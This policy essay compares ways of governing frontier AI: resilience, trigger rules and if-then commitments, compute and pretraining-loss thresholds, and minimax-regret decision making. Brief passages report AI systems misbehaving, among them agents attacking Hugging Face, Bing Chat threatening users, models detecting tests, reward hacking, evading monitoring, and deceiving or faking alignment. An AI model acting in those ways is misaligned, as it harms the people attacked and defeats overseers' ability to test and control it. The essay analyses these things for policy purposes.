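Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience in place of most restrictions. Their May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, defines resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

Several measures can help protect hospitals from criminals who lock their computers for ransom, whether the criminals use the newest AI model, an old one or none at all. Software companies can pay outsiders to report flaws in their products, and hospitals can install the fixes quickly. If criminals still get into a hospital's computers, separate backups let it keep treating patients, and a national warning service can tell other hospitals what to look for. A health regulator can check that hospitals do their part.

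Someone who uses AI to get instructions for making a biological weapon still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. Governments can have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, track who obtains dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the safeguards before anyone else does.

Resilience also helps with harms that nobody predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's social effects are harder to forecast than its abilities. Most observers did not expect chatbots to reinforce some users' delusions. Many did expect a wave of AI election manipulation, which had not materialized when the guide was written. A government that prepared only for the harms experts expected would have been ready for election manipulation but not for the delusions.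 Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so governments can act at many points after a model exists.

Part of their program still depends on a forecast. The original 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sorts its proposals into four groups. One protects democratic institutions, one lays the groundwork for technical defenses, and one helps however AI develops, but the last assumes that people remain in control of AI. Other supporters of resilience present it as an addition to limits on AI rather than a replacement for them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls adaptation a "crucial complement" to measures that change what AI systems can do.

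### Why limits on who holds AI may fail

Kapoor and Narayanan most want to avoid nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous abilities scarce by controlling who can get powerful models. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has been partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main methods are widely known and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A cheaper way to train models could give many people dangerous abilities at once, and a government that had relied on restrictions would have little else to protect it.

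They also expect restrictions to grow. A government that wanted to keep an ability scarce for years instead of months would have to restrict open models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. The United States once took some similar steps with encryption, limiting exports of encryption software and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

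Kapoor and Narayanan accept some interventions, but they call for stronger justification the more a measure acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. By this standard they regard limits on chip exports as modest, and they think voluntary tests before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare.

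Someone can accept this argument and still expect rapid progress. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that very capable models could allow misuse that kills thousands or even millions of people, but she thinks strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, adds that broad access lets defenders secure their systems with the same tools that attackers have. He says he would reconsider if he believed a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction.

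The claim that restrictions must keep expanding is weaker against pacing than against nonproliferation. A rule that reserves computing power for customers limits how fast a few large companies advance, and it doesn't require anyone to keep existing models secret. It would probably also slow the companies that copy the leaders. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to burdening people who have done no harm still applies.

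### When waiting is worth something

Economists have another argument for delay, which applies even when people can assign probabilities to outcomes. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is coming, waiting is valuable because it keeps a choice open, even if acting now would be better than never acting.

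Suppose a government is considering a licensing system for powerful models and thinks the danger is equally likely to be serious or slight. If it is serious, licensing saves €60 billion after costs. If it is slight, licensing wastes €40 billion. Acting now is therefore worth €10 billion on average. But suppose a year of research would show whether the danger is serious. Starting a year late reduces the saving to €50 billion, but the government would start only if the danger was serious, so waiting is worth €25 billion on average.

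This assumes that the government could never undo the licensing system. Suppose instead that it could drop the system after a year, losing only €5 billion, and that the harm is irreversible. If the danger is serious and the government waits a year, there is an even chance that the harm happens in that time, and licensing would then save nothing.

| What cannot be undone | Value of acting now | Value of waiting a year |
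|---|---|---|
| The rule | 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = €10 billion | 0.5 × 50 = €25 billion |
| The harm | 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 5 = €27.5 billion | 0.5 × 0.5 × 50 = €12.5 billion |
| Both | 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = €10 billion | 0.5 × 0.5 × 50 = €12.5 billion |

Arrow and Fisher concluded that governments should be slower to approve projects that permanently destroy natural areas. Their reasoning is a case for delaying whichever step is irreversible, which for AI could be a new law or a new model. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about a permanent expansion of government power, while supporters of pacing worry about a permanent catastrophe. If both are right, the choice can be close, and much depends on how easily governments can repeal a rule in practice.

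Waiting is also worth much less if the government learns little in the meantime. If it learned nothing from the year of research, it would face the same decision with less to gain, and the value of waiting in the first row would fall from €25 billion to €5 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 search for cruxes gives some reason to expect that the government would learn little, since even one of the best cruxes it found would have done little to narrow the disagreement between the two sides.

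### Demands for proof

Governments can influence how much they learn about AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that politicians who say they are waiting for evidence often do little to collect it, and that industries have long used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California bill on advanced AI, saying that current evidence did not justify its precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom also called for evidence-based policy when he vetoed the bill.

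The resemblance shows that companies can exploit this kind of language, not that everyone who uses it is stalling. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor among the people who want to wait for better evidence, but the two also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal.

The critique is stronger when it argues that missing proof of a harm from AI may partly reflect where people have looked. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, so they find a model's openly offensive statements more readily than its subtler biases. A good record can also mislead people. Nine successful launches helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986.

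Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, much as banning an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, much like a rule requiring nutrition labels. Poor understanding of AI can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing knowledge.

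Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would give governments more information about AI, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for employees who report violations. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI risks. Critics say such rules are a burden and could lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to take the most demanding measures, and that if the information later persuades lawmakers to pass stricter rules, democracy is working as it should.

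This makes the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor fairly small. They also support transparency, auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers. A government that intends to wait has an especially strong reason to make companies report what they know. One of the 15 measures would give officials complete documents and the public redacted ones. Officials might then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published report, though the public still would not.

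### Where governments stand

President Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't only oppose regulation; they also want the government to act. In May, they complained that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the debate support. The administration has since told developers to hire outside auditors, which is a step in that direction. But it has also made the kind of one-off interventions they object to. They criticized its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and its June order against the company was similar. A government that refuses to write general rules may end up relying on such orders when something alarms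 it.

China regulates AI more according to how it is used. Casper and colleagues list separate Chinese rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services. But China also requires developers to register their models, so it does not rely on resilience alone.

### Whether defenses can spread fast enough

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have invested too little in resilience. Building it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to change what they do, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. They blame the difficulty of building resilience on the procedures and veto points that the US government has accumulated over decades.

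Their own theory implies that this problem is worse, because the delays they expect to slow AI's spread also apply to a hospital that needs better defenses. They acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait through these delays. A criminal can use a new model on the day it appears, while a small hospital has to find the money, hire someone and test the repairs.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that society has survived such changes before. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because those tools only find flaws, while AI agents can now also carry out attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was painful too, when 15-year-olds could for a while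 bring down leading shopping sites. They think government help might plausibly have reduced the damage.

Some defenses can spread quickly. For example, the maker of a web browser can repair millions of computers with one update. Where defenses spread more slowly, restricting access to an AI system for a few months could give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Resilience may therefore still require a little restriction, though it is meant to replace it, at least for abilities that favor attackers. Resilience also helps least against harms from which nobody recovers, which worry supporters of pacing most.

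Governments also have a selfish reason to pay for strengthening society. RAND argues that the value of AI to a country depends on how much of the benefit is left after accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that manages these well gains an advantage over its rivals. This argument may appeal to politicians who care more about competition with China than about AI safety.

### After the results of 2026

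Narayanan has qualified his earlier claim, quoted by O'Reilly, that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to the usual pattern of slow adoption. In July 2026 he told a machine-learning conference, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still held that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview with Yascha Mounk the same year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he again said that the big changes would take decades.

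Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that the discontinuity was close. In an August essay, listed in their *At a glance*, they argued from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The findings in METR's report on Anthropic, published three months later, don't clearly contradict them, because most of the help METR described was AI assisting human researchers. Someone who accepts all of METR's figures could still call the result very fast progress by ordinary means.

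The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into Kapoor and Narayanan's framework, because the harm came from development rather than deployment. Limiting who may hold powerful models would not have prevented it unless OpenAI itself had been refused one. Better defenses at Hugging Face might have helped, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, but so might rules for how companies test their models.

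Williams is broadly sympathetic to the skeptics, but he thinks their reasons for doubting forecasts of imminent superintelligence are good, not decisive. The best reasons concern how fast and how far AI will advance, not its general direction. He concludes that skeptics have to allow that they may be wrong, and that this should weigh heavily on what societies decide. A government that chose resilience because it expected AI to behave like earlier technologies would then need a way to notice, early enough to act, if AI stopped behaving that way.

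## The case for rules that tighten when set evidence appears

A trigger rule sets out in advance what evidence to look for and what to do if it appears. Until then, the rule requires little beyond testing. People who expect AGI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2070 can agree on such a rule now, because they don't have to agree on when the evidence will appear, or whether it ever will.

An if-then commitment requires an AI developer to have safeguards Y in place if its model has ability X, and to delay releasing or developing the model if those safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Someone who thinks X is close expects the commitment to bring strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks X is decades away expects to pay for some tests and little else.

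The earlier break-even example shows how wide this agreement could be. In that example, setting up an agency wasted €30 billion if AI progress was slow and saved €80 billion if it was rapid. Suppose the government instead spends €1 billion on tests and sets up the agency only if they detect a dangerous ability. If progress is rapid and the tests detect the ability four times out of five, early enough for the government to act, this policy gains 0.8 × 80 − 1 = €63 billion on average.

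| Policy | Rapid progress | Slow progress | Worthwhile if the chance of rapid progress exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the agency now | +€80 billion | −€30 billion | 27% |
| Set it up if tests find the ability | +€63 billion | −€1 billion | 1.6% |

The trigger is also better than acting now as long as the chance of rapid progress is below 63%. Someone who puts that chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% should therefore prefer the same rule. But if the tests would find the ability only 40% of the time, acting now is better once the chance is above 37%. The argument depends on good tests and on warnings that come early enough to act on.

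### The parts of a trigger

A working trigger needs a measurable ability, a threshold, a safeguard that applies beyond the threshold, and someone who checks. Karnofsky's main example concerns advice on making weapons. The other example comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes them.

| | Karnofsky's example | Anthropic's policy on AI research |
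|---|---|---|
| Ability | Advising someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon | Speeding up AI research |
| Line | A malicious person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing the weapon | One year brings two years' progress at the old pace, plausibly because of AI; or a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost |
| Safeguard | Determined users can't get the advice, and terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model | Anthropic records critical AI development work, strengthens security and checks its models for dangerous behavior |
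| Who checks | Specialists, perhaps from outside the company, who try to break the safeguards | Anthropic decides; outsiders review its risk reports |

This ability is hard to measure. The ideal test for Karnofsky's example would give amateurs a laboratory and an AI model and see whether they could make and release a weapon, which nobody can do safely. Researchers could instead have them work with a harmless microbe that poses similar difficulties, but that is slow and expensive. Most testers ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly probably can't replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may still be unable to guide an amateur through months of laboratory work. These tests are therefore better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by applying the safeguards once tests indicate that the ability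 is near.

The two examples differ most in what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky's bars the developer from releasing or even storing the model. Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do, and separately lists stricter measures that the company recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone.

### Why lawmakers chose to count computation

The main triggers in AI law are compute thresholds, such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 training operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. Developers above that threshold must report serious safety incidents. Those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, according to the legislative analysis *SB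 53 APCP analysis* (2025). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Lawmakers used the number of operations in a training run as a substitute for measuring a model's abilities, for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Auditors can compare it with chip and electricity records. Rules based on it also spare small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to be covered.

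The substitute works if more capable models need more computation, and for years they did. Kolt and colleagues report that training computation grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Each new GPT model from OpenAI was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which also cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do about 3 × 10^14 operations a second at most. If OpenAI achieved a third of that, GPT-4 took about

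25,000 × 10^14 × 8.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

The EU's threshold fell just below the leading model of 2023. If the earlier trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, so California's threshold fell between GPT-4 and its expected successor.

But OpenAI broke the trend with GPT-5, using less computation for its initial training than it had for GPT-4.5, the model before it. Transformer says this happened because companies had run short of chips and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models. GPT-5 came out in summer 2025, before SB 53 became law.

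### Which models the lines catch

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these included models that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training after the initial stage. These models therefore stay below California's threshold even though the state counts later training.

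Outsiders have to guess which models used more than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks Claude Mythos and Fable probably did, Opus 5.5 perhaps did, and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less.

| Operations used in training | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 | Covered as systemic-risk models | Covered | Claude Mythos and Fable |
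| 10^25 to 10^26 | Covered as systemic-risk models | Not covered | GPT-4; probably many Claude models released in 2026 |
| Less than 10^25 | Covered only if the Commission designates the model | Not covered | GPT-3; possibly some recent Claude models |

Anthropic trained many of its models with considerably less than 10^26 operations, so some may also fall below the EU's threshold, though nobody outside the company can tell how many.

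If Nesov is right about Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained it with at most five times as much computation as GPT-4. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimates that GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a person 4 minutes and that Opus 4.6 can complete tasks that take 12 hours, which is 180 times as long. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even its lower end, 5 hours, is 75 times as long as the estimate for GPT-4. A regulator who looked only at computation would have put these two models in the same class.

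A fixed computation threshold also becomes less effective over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations when SB 53 became law would need about 3 × 10^25 a year later and 10^25 a year after that. By the end of 2027, a developer could build an equally capable model without crossing either threshold.

SB 53 still covers any company with at least one model above the line, probably including Anthropic. But it requires companies to publish a safety report before release only for models above the line, and it would not apply at all to a company whose models all stayed below it. The legislators saw part of this problem, writing in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further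 legislation.

Treaties could have the same weakness. backslashN points out that Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would make new AI methods public because governments would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to exploit them. Based on the figures for GPT-4 and Transformer's estimate that a newer H100 chip does the work of about three A100s, 10^26 operations take around 40,000 H100s running for three months. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Inspectors would have to find groups of chips much smaller than the largest data centers, and this would get harder each year.

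Regulators can still use compute thresholds to decide which companies to look at first. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run deserves attention even if the model performs worse than expected. But a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

### A proposal to measure something else

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies base shared limits on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, considered this far better than counting computation, because a large part of the recent speed-up seems to come from using computation more efficiently (thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

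Kaplan made this disclosure in a reply to Pachocki. He argued that developers can make a model much more capable after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at practice tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on the same Anthropic index that METR used.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
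|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three of Anthropic's models had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The companies measure loss on different text, so a regulator could not safely compare their figures. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning. If developers accidentally reward the wrong behavior, models can learn to maximize their reward instead of doing what people want.

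He would combine several measures: scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Like Amodei, he also wants evaluators inside the companies and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. These measures are closer to what people fear than a compute threshold is, but they are much harder to check from outside, and applying them takes judgment rather than arithmetic.

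### Who can move a line

A legal threshold that will go out of date needs someone with the power to change it. The Commission must amend the AI Act's threshold when necessary. It does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they ask for more time.

Without changing the threshold, the Commission can also designate a single model below it as a systemic risk if the model's abilities or effects are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under the Act, it must consider benchmark results and numbers of users, among other things. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. The EU's threshold is therefore a presumption that both officials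 and companies can challenge, which makes it more flexible than California's.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year (Governor of California, 2025). Its review covers the definitions that contain the compute and revenue thresholds. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but the Legislature would have to pass another law to adopt them. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation and would have raised the bill's dollar amounts each year with inflation. Legislators could also adjust the compute threshold automatically, with a law that lowers it by a set fraction every year unless an agency decides otherwise.

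Neither the EU nor California has specified what evidence would require a change to its rules. Kolt and colleagues make this point about the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but they don't consider it a defect, because they think a rule that tries to foresee every contingency will fail. That is reasonable, but a power to revise a rule doesn't oblige anyone to use it. An official who can lower the threshold at any time can also delay doing so, and companies that benefit from the existing threshold have a reason to ask for more study.

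Rules that are very easy to change can also be easy to revoke. Kolt and colleagues note that in January 2025 President Trump revoked the previous administration's 2023 order on AI, which included reporting requirements.

A rule with a sunset clause expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The Commission's power to amend the threshold has a weaker form of sunset clause. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. A full sunset clause would address some of Kapoor and Narayanan's worries about permanent government power, and would suit a licensing system that might prove unnecessary. It would suit a safeguard against a growing danger less well, because opponents could end the safeguard just by delaying one vote.

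### Anthropic's threshold in autumn 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI research was tested within months. In August, the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

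Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of this disclosure. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

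The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. The company judged there, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy lets Anthropic act on acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed. This is sensible, since test scores reflect research already done. But it also makes the finding almost impossible to check, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions to METR's report covered forecasts for future models.

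It is harder to credit the threshold with what followed. The policy's response is mainly the recording, security work and model checks in the earlier table. Anthropic had already finished one related project on 6 October, almost three months early. This was an automated system that looks for ways around the company's safeguards on biological weapons, and it had to do at least as well as the outside testers the company pays (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)). The early finish supports Karnofsky's view that setting a threshold in advance helps a company plan.

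On 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay to the next model's training. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards, according to Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026). The company now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to speed up further development, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

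These are real disadvantages for a company in a close race. But the policy did not require a delay, and Amodei could have chosen to delay even if Anthropic had never set a threshold. Under Karnofsky's version, the company would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing.

### Tests that give the wrong answer

A trigger fails if testers miss the ability it depends on. Karnofsky acknowledges that a model may do much better with different instructions, extra training or more tools than it did in the test, so testers need skill and time to get its best performance. Abilities are even harder to detect in models that recognize when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues describe. A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model has memorized answers to similar problems.

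Even a test run honestly may be too imprecise for a legal threshold. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. If a law required strict safeguards at 24 hours, one regulator could leave the model alone based on the lower end of that interval and another could restrict it based on the upper end, without either misreading the data. Similarly, nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to distinguish Anthropic's acceleration figure of 1.97 from 2.

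Supporters of triggers have a partial answer, which is that a law can state in advance how to treat uncertainty. For example, it can apply the safeguard unless the developer shows that the model lacks the ability. When the safeguard imposes little burden, such as better protection against theft, a false alarm does little harm. When it is a long pause, the choice of which end of the range to use matters as much as the threshold itself. Experts who disagree about AI will then disagree about that choice, so a trigger postpones part of their argument without settling it.

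### Companies that rewrite their own lines

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. Version 3 of the policy dropped this consequence, its strictest, about nine months before the company met the threshold for AI research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic also said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

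Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Karnofsky supported dropping the pause promise. He now thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. The blogger thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes later agreements between companies and governments harder. He also gives the voluntary policies some credit, because Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when its models approached an earlier threshold, and its example led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

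Anthropic's argument is a good reason for a company not to bind itself alone, and an equally good reason for a government to bind all companies, because a legal limit removes the advantage of ignoring it. SB 53 only partly binds them. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalize a developer that doesn't follow it. But a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons, so a change like Anthropic's remains legal.

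Another objection is that people forget their triggers, or never write them down. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of a commitment someone might have written in 2020, which was to stop and find safeguards if AI showed signs of deceiving people or of faking agreement with their aims. Models have since done such things or come close, and development continued. The post proposes that companies honor the commitments they would have made. A list written afterwards is easy to fit to what happened, and people in 2020 might have chosen quite different signs. But the example shows why a trigger needs a date, written wording and someone responsible for it. Each new ability looks like a small step from the last one, and a company under commercial pressure can always find a reason to raise the threshold a little.

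### Triggers that nobody enforces

California has already found gaps in its AI safety law, SB 53. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, said Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier, broader bill. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, as CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, but a lawsuit can punish a company only after the harm is done.

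In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for better laws later, as do the process rules Casper and colleagues favor. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials power to check the companies' claims, so it needs people able and willing to do so.

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. They regulate who may carry out an audit but don't require any developer to have one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Auditors must register from 2029, although Governor Newsom has ordered the state to bring some of its deadlines forward by about a year. Registration won't remove auditors' conflict of interest. A METR employee told the state senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with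 the companies they audit, because they want to keep working with them.

A panel that Newsom appointed proposed stronger rules in November. State officials would set the safety standards, license the auditors and perhaps assign them to companies. Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The state could also cap the use of AI to build AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

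The panel's proposed emergency power is the closest to a true trigger. Officials could order a developer to stop a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed, and the developer could challenge the order in court while it was in force. Afterwards, the state would have to investigate and update its safety guidance. None of this is law, and legislators cannot introduce bills on it until they return on 7 December.

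## The case for measures that hold up in every scenario

How well a trigger rule works depends on whether its tests give warning in time, so a lawmaker choosing between trigger rules and immediate licensing seems to need another forecast. Planners of dams and coastal defenses have faced the same difficulty for decades. Some now look for a plan that does tolerably well in every future they take seriously, instead of asking which future is most likely.

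### Choosing the smallest regret

In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage described a way to choose a policy without assigning probabilities to scenarios. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does there than the best available policy would have done. The decision-maker finds each policy's largest regret across the scenarios, then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Economists call this rule minimax regret.

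Suppose a government can wait, license powerful AI models now, or pass trigger rules. The table shows the loss from each policy in billions of euros, with the regret in brackets. The loss includes both the cost of the policy and the damage it fails to prevent. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Policy | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
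|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 20 (10) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| License now | 30 (30) | 20 (10) | 20 (0) | 30 |
| Trigger rules | 5 (5) | 10 (0) | 40 (20) | 20 |

If progress is slow, waiting is best and loses nothing, so licensing, which loses 30, has a regret of 30. If progress is rapid, licensing is best and loses 20, so waiting, which loses 100, has a regret of 80. Trigger rules have the lowest maximum regret, although they are the best policy only in the moderate scenario.

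A government that wanted to avoid the largest loss would choose licensing, which never loses more than 30, over trigger rules, which can lose 40. But even the best policy would lose 20 of that 40, so the regret from trigger rules in that case is only 20.

Suppose the triggers fire late, so that trigger rules lose 80 in the rapid scenario instead of 40. Their largest regret rises to 60, and licensing becomes the better choice because its largest regret is 30. The choice switches to licensing once trigger rules lose more than 50 in the rapid scenario. Two lawmakers who disagree about when AGI will arrive could therefore still agree on a policy, provided they agree on how well the triggers would work. Under the break-even rule, they would have to agree at least roughly on the chance of rapid progress.

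### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

Real decisions involve more than three policies and three futures. Working at RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed a method for such cases, now known as robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

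An analyst using the method starts with a proposed policy and uses a computer model to calculate its results under a very large number of combinations of assumptions. The analyst then looks for what the failures have in common, changes the policy to deal with them and runs the test again. The analyst considers probabilities late, if at all, by asking how likely the bad conditions would have to be before a different policy became better.

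The losses in the table are simple enough to do this by hand. Compared with licensing, trigger rules save 25 if progress is slow and 10 if it is moderate, but lose an extra 20 if it is rapid. If s, m and r are the chances of the three scenarios, trigger rules do better than licensing on average when

25s + 10m > 20r

Anyone who puts the chance of rapid progress below 33% should prefer trigger rules to licensing, and anyone who puts it above 56% should prefer licensing. The lower limit is for someone who thinks progress will be either moderate or rapid, and the upper limit is for someone who thinks it will be either slow or rapid. Only people between the two limits need to argue about how likely slow and moderate progress are. If the triggers fire late, the limits fall to 14% and 29%.

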